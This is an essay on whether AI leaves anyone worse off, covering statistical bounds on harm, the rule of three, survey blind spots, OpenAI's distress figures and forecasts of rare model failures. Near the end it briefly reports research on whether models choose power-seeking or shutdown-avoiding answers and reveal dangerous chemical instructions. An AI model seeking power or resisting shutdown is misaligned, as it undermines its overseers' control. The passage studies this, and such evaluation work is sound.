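The 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress* finds that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first. Past a certain threshold they fall, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Someone trying to ensure that nobody loses could therefore rely partly on better jobs for a while, but would eventually face the cost of transfers again.

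### A gain for every type of user

An AI tool can raise total welfare and still harm some of its users. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* models tools that narrow a person's options and leave the final choice to her. In one example, Alice chooses among three routes. On her own, she picks the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise mistakenly picks the second best. If a map application shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best, so she benefits from a tool that does not share her ranking of the routes.

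The problem becomes harder when one algorithm serves people who want different things. If type *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the population, total welfare is the sum of each type's expected welfare multiplied by pᵢ. Uplift requires every type to gain in expectation, however small its share. Suppose 99 per cent of users have one set of preferences and the other 1 per cent have completely different ones. The algorithm that maximises total welfare fits the majority perfectly and leaves the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone.

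*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* proves that in some cases an algorithm achieves uplift with more randomness but not with less. Occasionally showing a different option can help the minority a lot while hurting the majority only a little. An algorithm never needs randomness to reach the highest total welfare. Requiring uplift usually lowers the highest total welfare an algorithm can reach, especially when one type dominates the population.

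Uplift is stricter than the Pareto test in one way, since every type has to gain. But it is weaker in a more important way, because it only concerns the expected result for each type. Suppose a type has 100 users, of whom 90 would find their best option alone and 95 find it with the tool. The type as a whole has gained, but the five users who miss their best option with the tool might all have found it alone. The tool could therefore have harmed anywhere from none to five users, and narrowing that range takes evidence or assumptions beyond the two success rates.

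The model also treats everyone of the same type as having the same preferences and the same tendency to make mistakes. Real people of the same type differ in both, so a tool can help most of them while regularly misleading a few.

### Universal benefit as payment for risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that everyone should benefit from AI because everyone alive bears its risks, whether or not they agreed to them. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI whose general abilities far exceed those of people. It assumes that superintelligence could arrive this century and that the risk of human extinction would not be very small. Their example of someone exposed to this risk is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that, if fairness matters, she should receive a portion of any benefits commensurate with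 her share of the risk.

They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself. This is particularly important when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, for example because they would be dead. Their aim of "universal benefit" is that everyone alive at the transition, or whom it could harm, gets "some share of the benefit".

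"Some share" may be much less than the argument requires. Let p be the probability of catastrophe and L the welfare the girl would lose in one. She can receive her share only if there is no catastrophe, so her prospects are no worse overall only if her gain G satisfies

(1 − p)G ≥ pL.

If p is 5 per cent, G has to be at least about 5 per cent of L. At 20 per cent, G has to be a quarter of L, and at 50 per cent it has to equal L, so the rest of her life would have to become twice as good. A token payment would not be enough. Even a large one would be no use to her if the catastrophe happened, and paying her would not mean she had consented, since she might have refused the gamble at any price.

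Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that the principle could discourage useful experiments. If innovators have to pay for the risks they impose but get nothing for the benefits they spread to others, their incentives could be worse than if neither counted. The argument also applies only when people are put at risk, so it doesn't support sharing the benefits of a translation service that endangers nobody.

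Another of their arguments does not depend on risk. If AI made the world rich enough, a small fraction of its wealth could provide for everyone. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give each of the 7.6 billion people then alive $40,000 a year if output were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so the six or so doublings needed would take about 200 years at that pace, but they expect advanced AI to make growth much faster.

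Like the compensation test, the calculation shows that the winners could afford to pay, but a rich state could still give nothing. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that in such a world it matters more to rule out the state giving nothing than to raise the expected amount it gives. They propose a floor, which would not prevent losses. Someone who would have earned $90,000 a year without AI and receives $40,000 with it has a share of the benefit but is still $50,000 a year worse off.

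## Estimating from an experiment how many people are harmed

Suppose an employment agency wants to know whether an AI job coach would harm any of its clients. It gives the coach to a random half of a large group of clients and records who in each half finds work within six months. Because chance decides who gets the coach, the two halves should be alike in every other way, and the agency can attribute a large difference in their employment rates to the coach. Assessors rarely get better evidence than this, but this experiment will not show how many clients the coach harmed.

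Every client has two potential outcomes, her result with the coach and her result without it. The coach harms her if she does worse with it than without it, and the share harmed is the fraction of clients it harms. The agency sees only one of the two results for each client and never learns the other. As Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, a doctor who treats a patient learns how the patient fares with the treatment, but never how the patient would have fared without it.

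### Averages, distributions and pairs of outcomes

Suppose the agency also measures welfare. Without the coach, a third of clients are at level 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. With it, a third are at 2, a third at 3 and a third at 4. For the total-welfare test, the agency needs only each group's average. For maximin, it needs each group's distribution of outcomes, meaning how many people are at each level. With the coach, the average rises from 2 to 3 and the lowest level rises from 1 to 2, so the coach passes both tests, at least for the clients in the experiment.

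To apply the Pareto test, the agency needs to know how many people have each pair of potential outcomes (their joint distribution). The table shows two possible distributions.

| Level without the coach | Level with it, if everyone gains | Level with it, if a third lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

The data would be the same whether the coach is a Pareto improvement or harms every client who would have done best without it. Total welfare and maximin are anonymous, meaning that they don't depend on who gets which outcome, so data from two separate groups of people are enough to apply them. The Pareto test requires both results for the same person, which no experiment can provide.

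### Bounds on the share harmed

An experiment can still rule out some possibilities. Suppose 50 per cent of clients find work without the coach and 60 per cent find it with the coach. Write p₀ for the success rate without the coach and p₁ for the rate with it. The people harmed are those who would find work only without the coach. All of them succeed without it, so they cannot make up more than p₀ of the clients, or 50 per cent. All of them fail with it, so they also cannot make up more than 1 − p₁, or 40 per cent. If the success rate had fallen, the share harmed would have to be at least as large as the fall. Therefore

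max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

In this case, the share harmed lies anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent. Both extremes fit the data:

| Clients who would find work | If the coach harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | 50% | 10% |
| Only with the coach | 10% | 50% |
| Only without the coach | 0% | 40% |
| Neither way | 40% | 0% |

A larger experiment would measure the two success rates more precisely, but it would not reduce the difference between the two columns. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) warns that an upper bound such as the 40 per cent is the highest probability of harm compatible with the data, and isn't evidence that so much harm occurs.

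*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) gives similar bounds for outcomes with more than two levels. The share of people harmed is at least the largest fall in the proportion who reach any given level. If 70 per cent of clients would earn at least £30,000 without the coach but only 64 per cent would with it, the coach leaves at least 6 per cent worse off, even if average pay rises.

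If people choose for themselves whether to have a treatment, and unrecorded differences between them affect both their choices and their results, researchers can never prove from the data alone that the treatment harmed anyone. They sometimes can with a randomised experiment, so randomisation helps with the Pareto test, although it doesn't reveal the share of people harmed.

### How knowing more about people narrows the bounds

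Suppose half of the agency's clients are office workers and half are manual workers, and the coach affects them very differently.

| Clients | Success without the coach | Success with it | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 90% | 50% | 40% to 50% |
| Manual workers | 10% | 70% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 20% to 30% |

The overall success rates are the same as before. But applying the formula to each group and averaging the results shows that the coach harms between 20 and 30 per cent of clients, so it certainly fails the Pareto test. The agency could give the coach only to manual workers. The overall success rate would then be 80 per cent, and the coach would harm at most 5 per cent of all clients. Some manual workers might still be harmed, because up to a tenth of them could be people who would have found work only without the coach.

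Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that more data of this kind will rarely settle the matter. The share harmed is identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine it exactly, only under a very strict condition. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, either everyone must have the same result with the treatment or everyone must have the same result without it. If no office worker could find work without the coach, for example, it could not cost any of them a job. In all other cases, the best an assessor can do is to calculate the bounds separately for people with each set of characteristics x and then average them:

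- lower bound = average of max(0, p₀(x) − p₁(x))
- upper bound = average of min(p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x))

Kallus applied these bounds to an experiment that gave unemployed people in France either standard benefits alone or benefits plus counselling from a public or private provider. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Public counselling had a slightly better average result than private counselling, so a policymaker might switch to it, especially if it was cheaper. Without data on people's characteristics, the bounds left open the possibility that the switch would harm nobody. When Kallus used characteristics recorded before the experiment, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero, even after he allowed for sampling error. Some people who would have found work under private counselling would therefore stay unemployed under public counselling.

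He found the same for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. But the characteristics narrowed the bounds only somewhat and could not show which individuals would lose. An assessor can look for groups whose average result falls, as the office workers' does, but some people in such a group may still gain.

Even when researchers know that a treatment harms someone, they may not know how. The job coach might harm a client directly, by giving bad advice about interviews, or indirectly, by persuading her to apply for fewer jobs. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) divides the share of people harmed into direct and indirect harm. These parts are even harder to measure than the total, because they depend on results that nobody could ever have, such as how the client would do if she got the coach's interview advice but applied for as many jobs as she would have without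 the coach.

Dividing people into smaller groups can never widen the true bounds, but it makes the estimates less reliable because each group has fewer people. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that four groups are enough. For any group of people, the lower bound is either 0 or p₀ − p₁, and the upper bound is either p₀ or 1 − p₁. Researchers can pool everyone who has the same combination of the two without widening the true bounds, but they have to predict which combination applies to each person. Liang and Wu use one part of the data to sort people and another to estimate the success rates, so bad predictions widen the bounds but don't make them wrong.

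They tried this on a trial of HIV treatments that compared a combination of two drugs with one of them alone. They counted a treatment as successful if the patient's CD4 immune cell count had risen after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Without patients' characteristics, the share harmed could have been between 0 and 43.6 per cent. One of their sorting methods narrowed this range to between 0.4 and 31.8 per cent, or 0 to 35.3 per cent after allowing for sampling error. Unlike the French experiment, the trial did not prove that anyone was harmed, but it could not rule out harm to about a third of the patients.

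### Testing whether anyone loses

Another method works for outcomes on any scale, and for small experiments. It starts from a test that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1935. Suppose the job coach has no effect on anyone's pay. Each client would then have earned the same in either group, so a researcher can shuffle the labels "coach" and "no coach" at random many times and calculate the difference in average pay each time. If the coach group earned much less in the experiment, and only 1 per cent of the shuffles produce a gap as large, the researcher has good evidence that the coach affected someone's pay.

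Critics object that this test is uninteresting because hardly any treatment has exactly no effect on anybody. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) reply in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that the same test can reject the much broader hypothesis that the coach leaves nobody worse off. If the coach helped some clients and harmed none, the coach group would tend to earn more than if the coach had no effect, so a large shortfall would be even less likely. A large shortfall is therefore evidence that the coach left somebody worse off. Caughey and colleagues point out that rejecting this hypothesis also means rejecting the claim that the treatment is a Pareto improvement.

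Comparing averages is a poor way to detect harm to a few people when many others benefit. In simulations with 120 people, Caughey and colleagues found that this method almost never detected individual effects in one direction when the average effect was zero or in the opposite direction. They recommend a statistic that gives more weight to extreme results, which could sometimes detect such effects. But if it gives them too much weight, one person's unusual result can spoil the test.

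A researcher can also calculate a confidence interval for the worst individual effect by repeating the test for losses of different sizes. The interval is one-sided, so the researcher might find with 90 per cent confidence that the worst-affected client lost at least £3,000 a year, but could not put an upper limit on her loss. If the interval includes zero, the researcher has not found a loser, but there may still be some. An experiment can therefore show that AI fails the Pareto test, but it can show that AI passes only in special cases, such as when everyone who has the AI gets the best possible result.

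The same approach can show that a treatment harmed at least a certain number of people. Caughey and colleagues reanalysed data on shoe workers exposed to benzene, matching 20 of them with 20 similar people who did not work with it. The researchers were 90 per cent confident that exposure would increase a type of chromosome damage in at least 15 of these 40 people. In at least 9, it would add 5 percentage points or more to the proportion of damaged cells, and in the worst affected person it would add at least 14.2 percentage points. Exposure was not random, so these figures depend on the assumption that the matching made the two groups comparable.

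### Should harm that nobody can observe guide policy?

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that decisions about a treatment should take into account how many people it harms, as well as its average effect. They imagine a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10 per cent of patients and kill another 10 per cent. A policymaker who cares only about averages would see no difference. But suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it has no effect on survival, everyone in pain has a reason to take it, whereas if it kills one patient in ten, people with mild pain would probably refuse.

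Mueller and Pearl show that combining a trial with data on people's own choices can reveal which is true. In another of their invented examples, a trial finds that 49 per cent of men survive with a drug and 21 per cent without it. When men can choose for themselves, 70 per cent take the drug, and the survival rate is 70 per cent both among those who take it and among those who don't. The argument assumes that both studies cover the same population, and that a man who chooses the drug fares as he would if the trial had given it to him. It then has three steps:

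- Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men. This is everyone who would survive without the drug, so all the men who choose it would have died without it.
- Men who take the drug and survive make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men. This is everyone who would survive with the drug, so all the men who avoid it would have died with it.
- The drug would therefore save 49 per cent of men and kill 21 per cent.

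Women have almost the same results in the trial as men, but a different pattern of survival when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Similar reasoning shows that the drug would save 28 per cent of women and kill none. The trial alone could not have revealed this difference between men and women.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether counterfactual harm, the kind that concerns Mueller and Pearl, is the right meaning of harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm when a patient does worse with it than she would have done without it. It causes interventionist harm when it gives a worse expected result for patients with the same known features, and experiments can measure this. Doctors often accept a new treatment if trials find that it is no worse on average than the old one, even though some patients may do worse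 with it. Sarvet and Stensrud take this as a sign that modern medical ethics may not equate "do no harm" with avoiding counterfactual harm.

The distinction matters most to people who think it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. If both kinds of death count equally, the share harmed cancels out and the averages are enough. But suppose a death caused by treatment counts double. A treatment that saves 30 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent then scores 30 − 40 = −10, and the rule rejects it even though ten more patients in every hundred would survive with it. A treatment that saves 10 per cent and kills nobody scores 10 and passes. A trial would give the same averages in both cases, so it cannot determine whether a treatment passes.

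Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) also answers Mueller and Pearl's example of the men. A doctor can ask a man whether he would choose the drug. The drug cuts survival from 70 per cent to zero among men who would avoid it, and raises it from zero to 70 per cent among men who would choose it. These are averages for groups the doctor can recognise, so she can tell whom to treat without considering anyone's unobservable pair of outcomes. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that if both approaches use all the available data, they always agree on whether those data prove harm. They add that the example allows exact figures only because of a very strange pattern, in which every man avoids the option that would certainly have killed him.

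Their proof weakens Mueller and Pearl's claim that counterfactual reasoning is necessary for detecting harm. It doesn't settle how much weight the harm should have, or how large the harm is when the data are consistent with a wide range of values. An assessor who applies the Pareto test has already accepted the counterfactual meaning of harm, because a treatment that saves 10 per cent of people and kills another 10 per cent fails that test whatever its average effect. But the test fails if even one person is made worse off, so the assessor can often reach a verdict by finding a recognisable group whose average outcome falls.

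Ranking several options by counterfactual harm raises another problem. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues that comparisons between pairs of treatments can go round in a circle. The same could happen with three AI tools and three equal groups of users:

| Users | Welfare with tool A | With tool B | With tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

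Replacing tool A with B harms a third of users and helps the rest. The same is true of replacing B with C, and C with A. Someone who approved each change because it helped more people than it harmed would end up back at A. The total-welfare and maximin tests avoid this because they rank all three tools equally.

### When AI reaches the control group

All these methods assume no interference, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's result. Kallus makes this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for most drugs, but often not for AI at work. Suppose the agency's clients compete for a fixed number of jobs, enough for half of them, and 50 per cent find work before the coach is introduced. The agency then gives the coach to half of the clients, and 60 per cent of these find work, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The coach seems to raise a client's chances by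 20 percentage points, but it has created no jobs. If every client had it, 50 per cent would still find work.

Interference can also hide losses. Suppose AI reduces pay in a trade from £30,000 to £27,000 a year, whether or not a particular worker uses it. Both groups in an experiment would earn £27,000, and the researcher would find no effect. Similarly, consider the worker discussed earlier, whose pay was already rising before AI reached her trade. A researcher who took AI away from a few workers like her would find that it was worth £12,000 a year to each of them, although they are all £3,000 worse off than they would have been in a world without AI.

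Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole towns instead of individuals, so that people who compete for the same jobs either all have the AI or all lack it. This leaves far fewer units to compare, and it works only if the towns have separate labour markets. Translators and programmers compete across borders, so giving AI to those in one town can affect pay in all the others. Once AI has changed a labour market everywhere, no control group is unaffected by it, so researchers have to estimate the baseline without AI from past data or an economic model.

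## Checking a claim about everyone from samples and averages

The claim that AI harms no one is hard to support. Even if an assessor could examine a person and see whether AI had made her worse off, finding a million unharmed people would still leave the claim in doubt, because one harmed person among those not examined would refute it. In practice, nobody can see this for an individual, so even a good experiment gives only bounds on the share of people harmed.

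### The rule of three

Suppose AI has harmed a share p of the population, and the assessor examines n people picked at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being unharmed, so the probability that all of them are is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard, the assessor rules out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

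Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", if there are no cases among n people, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had caused no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1 per cent, but not a rate of 0.5 per cent.

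If a random sample of one million people includes no one harmed by AI, the upper limit on the share harmed is three in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that means up to about 24,600 could have been harmed. If the sample is 1,000 people and again includes no one harmed, the limit is 24.6 million. To rule out even a single victim with the same confidence, the assessor would have to examine 95 per cent of the population, or about 7.8 billion people.

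### The probability that no one is harmed

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the number of people AI could have harmed, but doesn't give the probability that the number is zero. To calculate that, the assessor needs a prior, meaning the probability she gives each possible number before she sees the sample. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad studied the prior in which every number from 0 to the whole population N is equally likely.

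Take a population of three, from which the assessor examines one person and finds her unharmed.

| Number harmed | Prior probability | Chance of a clean sample | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/12 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 6/12, of which "no one harmed" contributes 3/12, so its probability is now one half. In general, if AI has harmed K people, the chance of a clean sample is C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Adding C(N − K, n) over all values of K gives C(N + 1, n + 1), so

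P(no one harmed) = C(N, n)/C(N + 1, n + 1) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

For a clean sample of one million from 8.2 billion, this is about 0.012 per cent, or one in 8,200.

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) explains that Broad found a different probability for the next person examined. If the first n people are unharmed, the the probability that the next one is too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the population. After a million clean results, the next person is 99.9999 per cent likely to be unharmed. The assessor can therefore reassure almost any individual, but she still has to think that AI has almost certainly harmed somebody.

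Many people have found this result hard to accept. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that it was "at variance with all our notions" (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, 2023). The statistician Harold Jeffreys called it "preposterous" because it meant we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples (*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, 2015). He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the universal claim a prior probability that doesn't shrink as the population grows. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that if the prior probability that no one is harmed is one half, and all other shares of people harmed are equally likely, finding no harm in a sample of n people raises that probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a sample of a million people, it would be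 99.9999 per cent.

The same sample can therefore leave the claim almost certainly false or almost certainly true, depending on the prior. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a formula in 1932 that covers both cases. If k is the prior probability that no one is harmed, and all other shares of people harmed are equally likely, a sample of n people with no one harmed changes that probability to (n + 1)k/(nk + 1).

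| Prior probability that no one is harmed | After a clean sample of one million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8.2 billion (Broad's prior) | 0.012% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9999% |

In each row the sample multiplies the odds on "no one harmed" by about a million. This assumes that any harm is as likely to affect 90 per cent of people as 0.001 per cent, which is doubtful for AI. A clean sample is strong evidence against very common harm, which would have shown up in it. If the assessor expects any harm to be rare, a clean sample is much less informative, because she would probably have seen one even if some people were harmed. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for this case. A clean sample of n people multiplies the odds by n/α + 1, where α is set so that the expected share harmed, if there is any harm, is 1/(α + 1). For an expected share of one in a million,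 a million clean results only double the odds, which raises a prior of 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

A prior near one half that AI as a whole has left no one worse off would be hard to defend, since a technology that changes so many jobs has very likely harmed someone. Such a prior would be more reasonable for a narrow tool with few ways to hurt anybody.

Prior knowledge can also make the rule of three look too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, although the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95 per cent sure that it is less than five times as risky, the upper limit after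 the trial is 0.11 per cent. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of probabilities, because a deliberately cautious figure can mislead when used in further calculations.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding upper limits together compounds their pessimism. Suppose the million people sampled come from 100 countries of equal size, with 10,000 from each. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 24,600 victims in each country. These limits add up to 2.46 million, a hundred times the limit from the pooled sample.

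### When the assessor can miss harm

Vets face a similar problem when a country claims that its cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) points out that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test, which is impossible. Vets instead choose a low "design prevalence", the minimum level the infection would reach if it were present. They declare the country free if their tests find no infection and would probably have detected it at that level.

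This is sensible for infections, which tend to spread. A person harmed by AI doesn't usually pass the harm on, so there is no reason to expect a minimum number of victims. With a design prevalence of one in 100,000, an assessor could declare the world free of harm from AI after about 300,000 clean results, even though up to 82,000 people might have been harmed.

Missed cases weaken the evidence further. If an examination detects only half of the people harmed, the upper limit doubles, to about 49,200 victims when a sample of one million shows no harm. With Broad's prior, the probability that nobody was harmed halves to about 0.006 per cent. Even examining all 8.2 billion people and finding no harm would raise it only to 50 per cent, because the examination could easily have missed one or two victims.

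False alarms cause the opposite problem. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* combines the two kinds of error in one formula. If the test detects a share Se of true cases and correctly clears a share Sp of everyone else, a randomly chosen person tests positive with probability

p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

A test for harm with 99.9 per cent specificity wrongly flags one in 1,000 unharmed people. Even if AI has harmed nobody, testing a million people will therefore produce about 1,000 false positives. Vets usually retest positive animals until they are sure, but an assessor of AI has no equivalent test.

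### What averages can refute

Averages are much easier to collect than individual gains and losses, and they can show that AI fails the Pareto test. If AI lowers a group's average, at least one person in the group has lost at least as much as the average fell. For example, if 2,000 translators earn £1,500 a year less on average than they would have earned without AI, at least one has lost £1,500 a year or more, and the losers have together lost at least £3 million a year.

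A rise in the average proves only that someone gained. Any number of other people may have lost, as long as their losses total less than the gains. If AI cost 24,600 people £10,000 a year each, the average for the world's population would fall by three pence a year, and a gain of about three pence each for everyone else would cancel that fall. Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal more losses, but every group's average can rise while some people in every group lose.

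The assessor also has to compare the same people before and after AI is introduced. Suppose five translators earn £20,000 a year and five earn £40,000, and AI puts the lower-paid five out of work. Average pay among working translators rises from £30,000 to £40,000, although half the group have lost their jobs. Official pay statistics often cover only people who have a job at the time, so average pay may rise because the worst-paid have left work.

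Chance can also make an average appear to fall. If an assessor tests 100 groups at the usual 5 per cent level, and AI has not affected any of them, she should expect about five false alarms. If she searches many groups for a loss, she needs either a stricter standard or a second set of data in which to check the groups she finds.

### People whom the data miss

The calculations above assume that everyone is equally likely to be sampled. If people whom AI has harmed are only a tenth as likely to be sampled as others, and a sample of one million includes none of them, there could still be up to about 246,000 of them instead of 24,600. If they have no chance of being sampled, there could be any number.

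According to Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (2013), household surveys typically omit, by design, homeless people, people in institutions, and mobile or nomadic populations. They also tend to include too few people from fragile households, slums and dangerous areas. Carr-Hill estimated that the surveys' sampling frames, the lists from which researchers draw their samples, missed 250 million people. His *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals* gives a figure of 300 to 350 million for surveys and most censuses.

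These estimates are more than a decade old, but they show how large the problem can be. If a survey cannot reach 250 million people, finding no harm in a sample of one million no longer limits the number harmed to 24,600. AI could have harmed all 250 million without affecting the result, and a larger sample from the same lists would still miss them. Many of the missing people are among the poorest, so the survey may also miss the worst-off person, whose welfare decides the maximin test.

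Usage logs may record every conversation with a chatbot, but they contain nothing about people who never use it. Translators who lose their work to an AI translation service may not appear in its logs at all, while the customers who replaced them with it appear as satisfied users. Users harmed by the service may also stop using it, which improves the company's figures on current users.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

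OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It gave percentages of the users active in a given week but no total. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, Altman had claimed 800 million weekly users earlier that month, so readers can convert the percentages into numbers of people.

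| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users are in more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million. A small test could easily miss these users. More than half a million weekly users had signs of psychosis or mania, but a random sample of 1,000 weekly users would have about an even chance of including none of them.

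The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, mainly because they have no baseline. OpenAI notes that emotional distress exists in every society, so a service with 800 million users will have many who are in distress for other reasons. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse, helped some, and made no difference to others. Researchers can't separate these cases using the percentages alone. They would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot.

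The percentages also depend on software that looks for signs in conversations and cannot make a diagnosis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives to detect enough real cases. If the software wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of users, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. The software will also miss people who are in trouble but don't mention it.

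Readers also can't calculate a yearly figure from a weekly one alone. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later measurements may not be comparable. A change in the percentages would therefore not necessarily mean a change in users' mental health.

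Multiplying these numbers by the error rates in OpenAI's safety tests would also be a mistake, because the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use. For one test, OpenAI chose difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time. Applying the remaining 9 per cent to 1.2 million users would suggest that the model responded badly to 108,000 people a week. Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a bad response, and their ratings of the same responses matched only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

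### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers often test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before releasing it, but a popular model may then receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the tests. The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong, but they also measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

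The same prompt can produce a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Even if each of a million prompts has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

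To forecast the worst prompts in a larger set, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a much larger n.

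In one set of experiments, researchers tried to forecast how likely Claude models were to reveal instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. They also forecast whether a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they caution that these answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

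These are useful warnings, but about a third of the forecasts would have made a developer too confident. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, but people who want to misuse a model will change their prompts when the first ones fail.

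The method can't show that a failure will never happen. If the line continues, the highest score keeps rising with the number of prompts, and the worst prompt's probability approaches one. A forecast can therefore suggest only how much use it would take for a failure to become likely. The method also covers only what a model writes, and AI can harm people in other ways. For example, a translation service could put translators out of work even if all its translations were perfect.

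### Evidence that does not depend on sampling

An assessor can sometimes support a claim about everyone by looking at the rules under which people use AI. The simplest rule is a right to refuse it. If a bank introduces an AI adviser but keeps its human advisers at the same price and quality, customers who prefer the old service lose nothing, and the assessor can conclude this without examining each of them. Customers who choose the AI presumably expect to gain from it, though they may be mistaken, and the AI may change what they want.

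The right to refuse AI protects people only if refusing leaves them as well off as they would be in a world without AI. The worker discussed earlier could refuse to use AI and still earn much less than she would in that world, because her competitors would keep using it. The bank's human advisers may lose their jobs as customers switch to AI, and they have no right to refuse it on the customers' behalf.

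Guaranteed compensation could protect these people too. If a fund promised to make up every loss, the assessor would not need to know in advance who the losers were, and sampling could help decide how large the fund should be. If a clean sample puts the number of losers at no more than 24,600, and none can lose more than £3,000 a year, about £74 million a year would cover them all. But the fund would have to decide which claims are genuine by estimating how each claimant would have fared without AI. People whom surveys miss may also be the least likely to claim, and money can't compensate someone who has died.

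Paying everyone the same amount would mean no one had to claim compensation, but the payment would have to match the largest loss. Paying everyone in the world £3,000 a year would cost £24.6 trillion annually, and whoever paid for it might end up worse off.

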